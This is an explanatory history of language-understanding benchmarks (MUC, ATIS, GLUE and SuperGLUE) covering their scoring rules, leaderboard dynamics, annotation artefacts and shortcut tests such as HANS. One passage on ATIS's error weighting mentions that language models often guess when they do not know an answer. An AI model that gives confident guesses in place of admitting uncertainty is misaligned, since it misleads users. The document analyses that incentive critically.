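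Sundheim and Chinchor also worried about how the evaluations affected research. Completing an evaluation took so much effort that groups needed discipline to resist "quick solutions" to difficult problems. This was especially true of groups with little money, but better-funded groups may have felt more pressure to compete for high scores. The organisers saw little use in asking research groups to turn their systems into products and tune them to one subject just for a test.

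An experiment during MUC-3 revealed one such shortcut. Chinchor and colleagues moved descriptions attached to names, as in "Venezuelan President Carlos Andres Perez", into separate sentences such as "Carlos Andres Perez is the Venezuelan president". They expected the simpler wording to help. Two groups volunteered for the test, and both systems did worse, losing 4 or 5 points of recall and 9 points of precision. Both had discarded sentences built around the verb "is", because these seldom contained anything the template required. Discarding them saved work on terrorism reports but would be a poor way to process most other texts.

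The choice of texts also made shortcuts possible. Several training and test reports covered the same events, and one attack appeared so often that the word "Jesuits" was a very good predictor of murder as the incident type. Chinchor and colleagues warn that MUC-3 scores may therefore have been higher than the systems would have achieved in real use.

The organisers checked for this problem in MUC-4 with a second test set, drawn from an earlier period and with a different mix of countries. The 17 systems averaged an F-measure of about 32% on it, compared with 31% on the regular test. This is evidence that the systems were not narrowly fitted to the events of one period. But the second set was easier in some respects, which, as Sundheim notes, may have hidden a drop in performance. Both sets also concerned Latin American terrorism, so neither tested how the systems would handle a different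 subject.

Another complaint was that systems increasingly relied on local *pattern matching*, which looks for word sequences such as "[person] was named [post]" without analysing the whole sentence. The early scores had not clearly favoured this approach. According to Sundheim and Chinchor, pattern matching succeeded in MUC-3 only when combined with linguistic techniques, and the two systems without linguistic analysis that returned for MUC-4 barely improved. But their developers had also invested little effort, so the method may not explain the result. By the end of 1993, the organisers nevertheless believed that too few groups were working on deeper understanding.

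### The MUC-6 redesign

In December 1993, DARPA brought researchers and officials together to plan MUC-6. They wanted to demonstrate immediately useful components, make systems easier to adapt to new subjects, and encourage deeper understanding. Grishman and Sundheim say each goal was partly a reaction to the earlier evaluations. Groups could choose which of the new tasks to enter.

The planners created the *named entity* task to be immediately useful. A system had to mark the names of people, organisations and places in a text, along with dates, times, sums of money and percentages. This helps in many applications and does not depend on the text's subject.

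To make systems easier to adapt, the planners returned to a simpler event template and gave participants about four weeks to prepare for it. They kept the subject, changes in company management, secret until then. People and organisations occur in almost any kind of event, so the planners also standardised the records for them, which let a group write the code once and reuse it. Producing these records became a separate task, called *template element*.

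The planners proposed three tests of deeper understanding:

- *Coreference*: identifying expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Mr. James" and "he".
- *Word sense disambiguation*: deciding which meaning of a word applies.
- *Predicate-argument structure*: working out how the parts of a sentence relate, including who did what to whom.

In the spring of 1994, volunteers tried to prepare reference answers for three tests, using a short newspaper article. For word senses they used WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and found some of its distinctions too fine to apply consistently. For predicate-argument structure, almost every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases led to new disputes. Coreference was also difficult, but the planners could simplify it by asking only whether two expressions referred to the same thing and dropping relations such as part and whole.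 In June they kept coreference and abandoned the other two tests.

Part of their reasoning was practical, since a score means little if experts can't agree on the reference answers. The planners also argued that word senses mattered little in extraction from a narrow subject area, and that most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures. This second argument is weaker, because the tests were supposed to encourage analysis that existing systems neglected. But the planners had recognised from the start that such tests assume a particular way of understanding language, and that better systems might work quite differently.

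The shorter preparation time also made the goal of deeper understanding harder to reach. Ralph Grishman, who chaired the planning committee, led a group at New York University that had long begun with a full grammatical analysis of each sentence. In *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*, Grishman (2025) recalls that this analysis processed only a few sentences a minute. The group could run its system over the training texts once or twice a day at best, which left little chance to find and fix errors. For MUC-6, the group replaced the full analysis with pattern matching.

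The group then read texts, added patterns and checked the results. On the training texts, recall rose from 29% to 48% in a week and finished at 54%. On the final test the system reached 47% recall and 70% precision, which Grishman considers a relatively good result. The group ignored some finer details, such as temporary holders of a post, because adding patterns raised the score more in the time available. Besides speed, another argument for the change was that the old program was so heavily geared towards analysing whole sentences that it sometimes made mistakes a more local method would have avoided.

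### Results and lasting uses

Named entity recognition was the clearest success of MUC-6. In *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, Sundheim reports that half of the 20 systems had an F-measure above 90%. The best reached 96.42%, almost the same as the 96.68% agreement between two human annotators. She judged that the problem of identifying common types of name was largely solved.

That judgement applies more to the test than to names in general. The test used 30 *Wall Street Journal* articles, chosen with a bias towards management changes. The best system lost almost 10 points, mostly on organisation names, when its makers ran it on the same articles in capital letters. Several systems also mistook "60 pounds" for money in a sentence about a man who had lost weight.

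The other tasks were harder. Most systems had 65–75% recall on the records for people and organisations, and five of the seven coreference systems had 51–63%. On management changes, most systems reached 40–50% recall and 60–70% precision. These figures were comparable to the best in earlier conferences, though Grishman and Sundheim caution that scores on different subjects are difficult to compare. Developers had also needed only weeks of preparation instead of months, which addressed a problem that the earlier scores did not reflect. Participants generally agreed that the reusable records had helped.

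The coreference task did less for deeper understanding than the planners had hoped. Much of the effort went into defining it, and Grishman and Sundheim hoped that a stable definition and the annotated texts would encourage more research later.

The series ended with MUC-7 in 1998, by which time 59 sites had taken part in at least one conference. Grishman writes that named entities, coreference, and the extraction of relations and events have remained the classic tasks of the field. The Automatic Content Extraction evaluations, which ran until 2008, extended these tasks from one subject at a time to general news, and later from English to Chinese and Arabic. Their 2005 event task covered 33 types of event, including arrests, elections and bankruptcies. Another series, Knowledge Base Population, began in 2009 and required systems to combine facts about a person or organisation from many documents,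 whereas the MUC tasks had treated each document separately.

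## What did the air travel task ATIS count as a right answer?

The planners of MUC-6 abandoned two tests of deeper understanding partly because experts could not agree on the reference answers. Researchers in DARPA's speech programme had faced a similar problem in 1990, when they designed the shared task Air Travel Information System (ATIS). In ATIS, a person asks aloud about flights, and a system looks up the answer in an airline database. As Hirschman, Bates and colleagues (1993) explain in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, the field had no generally accepted way to write down the meaning of a request. The organisers therefore compared only the database answers, so a system could analyse a request in any way as long as it found the right flights.

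ATIS answers were also meant to be scored by computer. Price (1990), in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, accepts that evidence that users like a system is encouraging and can even sell it, but argues that numbers are more convincing to people who can't watch the system. Automatic scoring also avoids human fatigue and bias.

### From a spoken request to a score

To collect realistic requests, the organisers gave volunteers travel problems to solve. In one of Price's examples, the volunteer plans a business trip to four cities for a client who enjoys flying on different kinds of aircraft. In the first recordings, volunteers thought they were talking to a computer, but one hidden person typed up their words and another searched the database. Five laboratories later made their own recordings, often with working systems in place of the hidden people.

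By 1992, the scoring worked as follows:

1. Annotators sorted the requests into three classes. A Class A request made sense on its own. A Class D request depended on an earlier one, as "Which of those serve breakfast?" would. Class X requests had no reference answer that a program could check.
2. For each Class A or D request, annotators used a database program to produce a *minimal* reference answer, the least that a right answer had to contain. Another program derived a *maximal* answer, the most that it could contain.
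3. Each system processed the requests in their original order, without being told their classes. For each one it either returned a database answer or declined to answer.
4. A comparison program marked an answer right if it contained everything in the minimal answer and nothing beyond the maximal one.

Suppose the request is "Which flights leave Boston for Denver before nine?" The minimal answer might list the flights, and the maximal answer might add their departure times. A table of every flight from Boston would count as wrong because it would include more than the maximal answer.

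The maximal answer, which set an upper limit on what a response could include, was a late addition. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, reports that people at a 1991 meeting suspected some laboratories of returning verbose answers instead of succinct ones. The new limit made that risky. MUC-4 also discouraged excess output, by fully penalizing superfluous templates.

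Annotators and developers also had to agree on what people meant by phrases such as "mid-afternoon" or "red-eye flight". A rulebook called the Principles of Interpretation settled these questions. It grew to about ten pages, drawn from some 10,000 requests, and Hirschman and colleagues thought it remarkable that such a short document was enough. Some conventions were less natural than others. Price expected "Are there any morning flights to Denver?" to count as a request for a list of flights, so the reference answer would be the list, not "yes".

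Laboratories could dispute the reference answers after a test. In the February 1992 evaluation, the adjudicators changed the annotations of 125 requests, or 12.9% of the test set. Only 20 of these changes came from differences of opinion about the rules or the context of a request. The others corrected software faults, annotation errors and bad transcriptions. Grading database answers had largely avoided arguments about meaning, but the reference answers still needed a lot of checking.

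### The price of a wrong answer

A system that declines to answer leaves the traveller without information, while a wrong answer may mislead them. The organisers thought that wrong answers might be worse, at least in some applications, and counted them double:

Weighted error = (requests declined + 2 × wrong answers) ÷ scorable requests

Two new hypothetical systems each receive 100 scorable requests. System A answers all of them and gets 10 wrong, while System B declines 20 and answers the other 80 correctly. Both have a weighted error of 20%, but only because a wrong answer counts twice as much as a declined request.

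| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error at weight 1.25 | Error at weight 2 | Error at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.5% | 20% | 30% |
| System B | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

System A wins at a weight of 1.25 and System B at a weight of 3, although neither has changed a single answer.

The weight also determines when a system should guess. Suppose its answer has probability p of being right. Declining to answer loses 1 point, while answering loses w × (1 − p) points on average, where w is the weight of a wrong answer. Answering therefore loses fewer points on average when p is greater than 1 − 1/w, which is 20% at a weight of 1.25, 50% at 2 and 67% at 3. At a weight of 1, which is equivalent to scoring by accuracy, a guess never scores worse than declining. This incentive matters again now that language models often guess when they do not know the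 answer.

The ranking of real systems could change in the same way. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, reports the results of the November 1992 evaluation, which had 674 scorable requests. In one test, where systems worked from accurate transcripts instead of speech, one entry from the Canadian laboratory CRIM answered nearly every request, while the entry from Paramax, an American company, left more unanswered. The errors below, at weights of 1.25 and 3, are calculated from the published counts.

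| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error at weight 1.25 | Error at weight 2 | Error at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIM | 497 | 158 | 19 | 32.1% | 49.7% | 73.1% |
| Paramax | 388 | 89 | 197 | 45.7% | 55.6% | 68.8% |

CRIM finished ahead under the official weight, but Paramax would have won at any weight above about 2.6.

The other Canadian entrant, INRS, got a slightly better score when its system answered nothing. Working from transcripts, the system gave 317 right answers and 327 wrong ones, for a weighted error of 101.5%. In the spoken test, its speech recogniser rejected every request, so the system gave no answers and its weighted error was 100%. Because wrong answers had a weight of 2, each one raised the error by as much as a right answer lowered it, compared with no answer. Any system with more wrong answers than right ones therefore scored worse than one that answered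 nothing.

Whether travellers would agree depends on how easily they notice mistakes. In *The cost of errors in a spoken language system*, Hirschman and Pao (1993) found that people using systems of this kind detected over 85% of misunderstandings in the next turn. With one system, detection took an average of 1.25 turns, and Hirschman and colleagues cite this experiment as grounds for a weight of 1.25 for that system. A second system, which made more errors but presented its answers in the same way, averaged 1.33 turns, and a third, which gave users different feedback, averaged 1.19.

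The appropriate weight therefore depended partly on how clearly a system showed what it had understood, which the ATIS score did not measure. A weight based on lost turns is also probably too low for some uses, because a traveller who misses the mistake and books a flight on the wrong day loses far more than a turn of conversation.

Later evidence fits the official weight of 2 better. *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) compares the harm of accepting a misunderstood request with the harm of rejecting one that the system had understood correctly. To the researchers' surprise, the two traded off equally over a wide range. The ATIS formula penalizes a wrong answer w − 1 points more than declining, and needless declining 1 point more than a right answer, so the two differences are equal when w is 2. But the Communicator was a different system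 and conducted dialogue differently, so this doesn't establish 2 as the right weight for ATIS.

### What the score left out

ATIS systems improved quickly under these rules. Between the February and November 1992 evaluations, the lowest weighted error fell from 30.1% to 12.3% on transcripts and from 43.7% to about 21% on speech. The two evaluations used different requests, so some of the fall may reflect an easier test, but the organisers selected both sets in much the same way. Hirschman and colleagues credit much of the then-recent progress to the shared collection of recordings, which reached about 14,000 requests.

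The score left out 328 of the 1,002 requests in the November test, about a third, because they were in Class X. The proportion ranged from 17% of the requests recorded at MIT to over 55% of those from AT&T. Pallett and colleagues report that the best speech recogniser, from the company BBN, made more errors on the Class X requests, with a word error rate of 14.5% compared with 4.3% on the scorable ones.

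Annotators had to exclude some replies to a system's questions. If a system asks which day someone wants to travel, the reply "Tuesday" makes sense only as an answer to that question, so it had to go in Class X. The scoring program also marked every question from a system wrong, because only a database answer could be right. Under the weighted formula, a system lost 2 points for asking a question and 1 for declining to answer. Sparck Jones noted that follow-up questions can make up for mishearing, but a developer preparing for an ATIS test had good reason to remove them. Hirschman and colleagues write that the method "actively discourages experimentation" with dialogues in which both sides can take the initiative.

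A system could also earn credit without understanding the request. If it recognised "Tuesday" as "Wednesday", and every flight on the route ran daily, its database answer would still count as correct. The traveller would see Wednesday flights and reasonably think the system had made a mistake. But a useful answer that broke one of the rules earned nothing, because ATIS, unlike MUC, did not give half credit for partly correct entries.

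The score also did not measure speed, although a slow response greatly affects a conversation. The recordings reflected the faults of the systems used to make them. Volunteers sometimes repeated a request or corrected a mistake, so every system in the test had to process corrections of errors it had not made.

Hirschman and colleagues report that several laboratories' demonstration systems had begun to diverge from the ones they entered in the tests, so the laboratories were maintaining two versions. Part of the reason was that a program scored the tests by comparing database answers, and people using a system had other needs.

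Most of these limits came from testing systems on recorded requests, which made the evaluation practical and repeatable. A recorded speaker can't answer a question, so no change to the scoring formula could have made the recordings a fair test of a system that asks one. Price acknowledged in 1990 that the needs of a common evaluation sometimes conflicted with those of a well-designed system.

### The trial with real users

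In October 1992, the working group that coordinated ATIS tried a different evaluation method. BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and SRI entered spoken systems, and Paramax entered one with typed input. Each laboratory recruited eight people, each of whom used that laboratory's system to solve four travel problems with known solutions. The organisers recorded whether people solved the problems and how long they took, and gave them a satisfaction questionnaire.

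Reviewers then read the *logfile*, a time-stamped record of every exchange between a user and a system. They marked answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and judged whether the system's questions and error messages were appropriate. This gave developers credit for behaviour that the official score treated as failure. Each travel problem took only 5 to 15 minutes to review, and developers found the reviews unexpectedly useful for locating faults in their dialogues.

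The reviews were harder to turn into a ranking. Any two reviewers agreed about 90% of the time, and agreement fell as more reviewers took part. That is good enough for finding faults, but the best systems were close together. In the November test on transcripts, the top entries from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, BBN and SRI answered 93%, 89%, 85% and 85% of the scorable requests correctly. That 8-point range was smaller than the roughly 10% rate at which two reviewers disagreed. Some disagreements would cancel out in an average, but the group did not yet know how to combine several reviewers' judgements into a statistically reliable score.

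The users also varied, and each laboratory tested its own system on its own recruits, so a good result might have come from a better system or from quicker people. Some travel problems caused trouble for every system, and a few caused trouble for particular systems. Some users could not find a solution and others did not follow the instructions about what to report, so completion rates and times were hard to interpret. The number of requests per problem was also ambiguous, because a user who asked many questions might be frustrated or might be enjoying the system.

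Hirschman and colleagues proposed using more people and training them all to the same standard. They also considered bringing every system to one place, where the same person could try several. This would remove some of the variation between groups of users. But each laboratory would have to move its system, and the organisers would have to allow for the order in which people tried the systems.

The trial could not show how well the official score predicted success with users. The group had hoped to compare the two sets of scores, but at several laboratories the system that talked to people could no longer produce answers in the official format. Reviewers had also used the official rulebook to decide which answers were correct. Hirschman and colleagues wanted the next trial to use definitions that reflected how useful an answer was to the person asking.

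DARPA returned to live travel planning in its Communicator programme. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) compared word error rates with task completion and user satisfaction in the programme's 2000 and 2001 evaluations. Extra recognition errors reduced task completion only about half as much in 2001 as in 2000. Sanders and colleagues attribute the change to better strategies for finishing a task despite misheard words. If so, developers had made the systems more useful in a way that a speech recognition score could not have measured.

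### A second life as a labelling task

Researchers kept using the ATIS requests long after the official evaluations, but with a different kind of right answer. *What's Left to Be Understood in ATIS?* (Tur, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, 2010) describes two tasks. *Intent determination* means identifying what a request is for, such as a flight or a fare. *Slot filling* means labelling the words that supply details. In "American airlines leaving Phoenix", for example, a system has to label "American airlines" as the airline name and "Phoenix" as the departure city.

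The usual version for slot filling has 4,978 requests for training and 893 for testing. Systems receive only the text, so they do not have to recognise speech, and they are not scored on whether they can find a flight. The training requests are all Class A, meaning that they can be understood without the rest of the conversation. Researchers produced the labels by automatically converting the old database queries. The 1990 organisers had graded database answers to avoid imposing one way of representing meaning, but the new task did impose one, with 127 possible labels.

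By 2010, Tur and colleagues reported error rates below 5% on both tasks but argued that the requests were still useful for research. Béchet and Raymond (2018) wrote in *Is ATIS Too Shallow to Go Deeper for Benchmarking Spoken Language Understanding Models?* that ATIS was still the main benchmark for neural networks in this area. They examined the remaining errors to find out whether anything was left to learn from them. Niu and Penn (2019) report in *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems* that Béchet and Raymond concluded ATIS was too shallow for neural networks to gain anything more of substance, and traced roughly half of the remaining errors to the reference labels.

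Niu and Penn checked the 2,837 labelled slots in the test set and found mistakes in 65, or 2.29%. The best systems had reported error rates between 1.2% and 6%, so a system could lose as much from bad labels as from its own mistakes. In one request, Denver was labelled as the departure city when it was the destination. Another 46 requests contained a placeholder in place of a rare word. Seven of these asked only what the missing word meant, so no system could label them with confidence.

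Researchers often reported gains smaller than this. Two neural models from 2016 and 2017 had published F-measures of 95.66% and 95.79%, a difference of roughly four slots in a test set with 65 faulty ones. *Benchmarking benchmarks*, a follow-up to Béchet and Raymond's study, warns that differences between systems on ATIS and similar datasets are often not statistically significant and can result from biases in the data or the labels.

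Niu and Penn corrected the labels, discarded the requests that nobody could repair, and compared five neural models with a grammar of 330 hand-written rules. On the repaired test set, the grammar reached 95.82% and the neural models ranged from 95.77% to 97.61%. The grammar could fully analyse only about 80% of the requests and pieced together partial analyses for the rest. Even so, its score strongly suggests that the ATIS requests have little variety, since a small set of rules, about half written specifically for air travel, nearly matched the neural models.

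In a further test, Niu and Penn replaced each name with another of the same kind that had never appeared in that role. For example, Toronto appears in ATIS as a departure city and a destination but never as a stopover, so they made it one. A system that understood the wording of a request should have handled the change, but the F-measure of the best neural model fell from 97.61% on the repaired test set to 84.31%. They explain that models had in effect learned that Toronto is never a stopover.

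They apply this criticism to recent neural models in general, but the evidence is much stronger for the best model than for the other four. Those four lost between 3 and 4 points on the repaired test set, and the hand-written grammar lost almost 3. A fall of that size could have other causes, such as names that were harder for any system to process, but the best model's 13-point fall is difficult to explain that way. The usual test set had concealed this model's weakness because the cities in it mostly kept their familiar roles.

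### ATIS in 2026

Researchers still use ATIS, sometimes in altered form. The datasets in *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2026) include MixATIS, whose makers joined ATIS requests into longer ones with several intents.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares ways of detecting intent in the original ATIS requests. RoBERTa, a small neural model trained on ATIS examples, reached 95.9% accuracy, and a simple statistical classifier based on word counts reached 95.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model that received only the list of possible labels, reached 84.1%. A system that always answered "flight" would score about 71%, because that is the share of test requests with that label. When Rodrigues and Vas weighted every intent equally, the simple classifier scored 68.0% and RoBERTa scored 63.1%.

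ATIS has some peculiar compound labels, such as one for requests about both a flight and its fare, and the language model often returned plausible combinations that did not match them. It had seen no examples of these conventions, while the other systems had seen almost 5,000, so its low score does not show that it understood the requests less well. On CLINC150, a broader dataset with 150 intents, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from RoBERTa's. Rodrigues and Vas expect that a few examples in the prompt would narrow the gap on ATIS. For a company with a fixed set of labels and plenty of examples, they still recommend the small trained model, which took 2.4 milliseconds per request, compared with almost a second for the language model.

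## How did GLUE make one average the measure of language understanding?

MUC tested fact extraction and ATIS tested answering flight requests, so a good score on either supported a claim about that one task. In April 2018, researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind published a benchmark with a much broader aim, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). It combined scores on nine tests into one average, and Raji and colleagues say the field came to treat that average as a general marker of its progress. The scores below date mostly from 2018 to 2023, and the faults critics found were in the models of those years.

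### Nine tasks and one average

Most systems at the time worked on a single task and struggled with unfamiliar kinds of text. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems that carried knowledge from one task to another. They chose nine existing English datasets that researchers considered difficult and interesting. Some had very little training data, so a system that learned each task from scratch would do badly on them.

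Four of GLUE's nine tasks are forms of *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it might or might not be true.

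The table includes scores for people and for BERT, a Google model from October 2018, taken from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Where a task has two metrics or two test sets, the table shows the average of the two scores.

| Task | What a system decides | Metric | Training examples | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 |
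| SST-2 | Whether a film review sentence is positive or negative | Accuracy | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | Accuracy and F-measure | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy and F-measure | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Two correlations with human ratings | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 |
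| MNLI | Whether a hypothesis follows, contradicts or is neutral | Accuracy | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | Whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question | Accuracy | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Whether a hypothesis follows or not | Accuracy | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | Accuracy | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **GLUE score** | | Average of the nine | | **87.1** | **80.5** |

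The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and GLUE multiplies it by 100. The overall score averages the tasks with equal weight, so it mixes percentages with correlations, and the 146 test items in WNLI count as much as the 391,000 in QQP.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a *diagnostic set* of 1,100 inference examples, each labelled with the aspects of language it tests, such as double negation or knowledge of the world. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. Results on the set appeared on the website by category but did not affect a system's rank. The researchers describe the set as a tool for analysing errors and comparing models qualitatively, "not as a benchmark". The best of the first systems scored 28 on it, on a scale like that of the Matthews correlation, while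 six NLP researchers averaged 80 on a sample.

The makers of GLUE therefore published a description of each system's weaknesses alongside its rank. But a developer who wanted to move up the leaderboard had no reason to work on those weaknesses. In 2023, one of the five best systems on GLUE's successor scored −0.4 on the diagnostic set, no better than guessing, while the other four scored between 67.8 and 72.9. The gap is so large that the low-scoring system's developers may not have seriously attempted the diagnostic set.

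### A leaderboard without a deadline

GLUE also changed how researchers took part. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical shared task, in which teams submit their results by a deadline, often write a description of their system, and may meet at a conference workshop. GLUE's leaderboard was always open. Anyone could download the test sentences, run a system on them and upload its answers, which a program scored on arrival. Visitors to the site could then see the system's rank and a short description of it.

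This let researchers compare a new method with its rivals without waiting for the next conference. But GLUE's test sentences stayed the same, whereas the MUC organisers could use fresh documents each time. A developer who submits many versions learns a little about a hidden test from each score. The site therefore withheld the answers and limited users to two submissions a day, although only four of the nine datasets had previously unpublished test answers. The next version of the benchmark added a limit of six submissions a month.

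### The rise of pretrained models

Scores rose quickly in the first 15 months.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best system in the GLUE paper | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT, from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | Best system on the leaderboard | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

GPT, BERT and XLNet all relied on *pretraining*. Their developers first trained each model on a huge amount of unlabelled text, for example by having it predict missing words, then adapted it to each task using that task's labelled examples. The best GLUE baseline trained on each task separately, with pretraining only for single words, had scored 63.7.

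GLUE was well suited to testing this idea because it covered nine tasks, and a high score on just one might have come from a design that worked only there. BERT improved on earlier systems on most of the nine, with very little redesign for each. The small datasets were especially informative. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3% by mid-2019. GLUE also allowed any system design, whereas an earlier collection of tests, SentEval, accepted only systems that turned each sentence into a separate list of numbers.

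This is the best evidence that the average was useful. It supported the claim that one training method transfers to many tasks, and later general-purpose language models grew out of that method. Pretraining didn't originate with GLUE, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) attributes the gains to larger models, more data and computing power, and better designs. But GLUE gave researchers a quick, public way to see that the method worked.

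It was harder to tell from the average where a gain came from. Much of the final gain that took systems past the human baseline came from a single task, WNLI, which had 146 test items. For most of GLUE's first year, no system had scored above 65.1% on WNLI. A system could get that score by always giving the most common answer, and many developers submitted exactly that. Then several groups found a way to generate extra training examples by rule, and accuracy rose to 90.4%. That rise added 2.8 points to the nine-task average, more than twice the 1.3 points by which XLNet passed the human score of 87.1.

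### SuperGLUE

The makers of GLUE had expected this and were already preparing a harder version. They asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They tested a BERT-based system and a group of people on the suitable ones, then dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. SuperGLUE appeared in May 2019 with eight tasks. In the table, BERT++ is BERT with additional training on related datasets for four of the tasks.

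| Task | What a system decides | Metric | People | BERT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a passage | Accuracy | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| CB | Whether a text commits its writer to a claim | Accuracy and F-measure | 97.4 | 87.6 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences gives the cause or effect of an event | Accuracy | 100.0 | 73.8 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are true | F-measure, and share of questions with every answer judged correctly | 66.9 | 47.1 |
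| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news article | F-measure and exact match | 91.5 | 71.7 |
| RTE | Whether a hypothesis follows or not | Accuracy | 93.6 | 79.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Accuracy | 80.0 | 69.5 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | Accuracy | 100.0 | 64.3 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | | Average of the eight | **89.8** | **71.5** |

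In SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues again weighted the tasks equally, explaining that they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. They presented the benchmark as a measure of progress toward "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English", but their selection rules made it narrower. They excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes, and required an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgement, which ruled out some tasks in which a system has to write text. These rules were sensible for a leaderboard that scores entries automatically, but the resulting benchmark tested whether systems could choose or find short answers about English texts.

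SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set and added a second one, Winogender, to detect gender bias. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in a pronoun's gender, and the *gender parity score* is the share of pairs for which a system gives the same answer to both examples. BERT++ scored 99.4%, almost the same as the human score. But it was right only 51.4% of the time, and a system that gives the same answer to every question gets perfect parity. Wang and colleagues warned that parity is meaningful only when accuracy is also high, and that even a good result on both does not prove a system unbiased.

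### Shortcuts in the inference tasks

While scores were rising, other researchers checked how models were getting the right answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that was given only the hypothesis. Nobody should be able to tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" follows from a premise they haven't read, but the classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a large inference dataset, and for 53.9% and 52.3% in the two test sets of MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

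The clues came from the way people had written the data. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many used the same shortcuts. To contradict the premise, they added "nobody" or "never", or said that somebody was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose, which also made the sentence longer. For a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The example about the two dogs comes from SNLI's instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues think it probably encouraged some of these habits. They call such accidental clues *annotation artefacts*.

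They then divided the test examples into those the classifier got right without the premise ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 77.0% on the full first MNLI test set, 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. The models clearly depended on the clues, but 64% is far above the one in three expected from guessing, so they had also learned to use the premise. The hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons.

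Discarding the easy examples would not solve the problem. If an organiser removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that the answer is *not* a contradiction. Using language models as writers doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that saw only the hypothesis again did well on three datasets written by such models. This result doesn't measure how well the models themselves draw inferences. Researchers are still looking for training methods that weaken these shortcuts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a method that gives less weight to examples with strong clues, although accuracy on SNLI was only 0.20 points lower without the method.

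A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assumed a hypothesis was true whenever its words all appeared in the premise. This usually works on MNLI, whose training data contain 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that break it. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS around this rule and two narrower versions of it:

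- *Lexical overlap*: the premise implies any sentence made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the premise implies any unbroken string of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: the premise implies any complete clause or phrase within it. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept".

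For each rule, HANS has five sentence patterns where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples of each pattern. The researchers tested four models trained on MNLI. BERT, the best of them, had 84% accuracy on MNLI itself. On HANS, it scored at least 95% wherever a rule gave the right answer. Where the rules gave the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

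The sentences are odd, and people also found them harder than MNLI's. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of example, so they probably weren't relying on the same rules.

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 examples with the same patterns as HANS to the training data. BERT then answered almost all of HANS correctly, while its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI accuracy therefore could not show whether a model followed the misleading rules or had learned to avoid them on these patterns. The experiment also shows that the fault lay largely in the training data, since the same model could learn to avoid the rules. But this learning did not always extend to patterns the researchers left out of the training data. BERT handled some of those well and failed completely on others.

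### Testing one skill at a time

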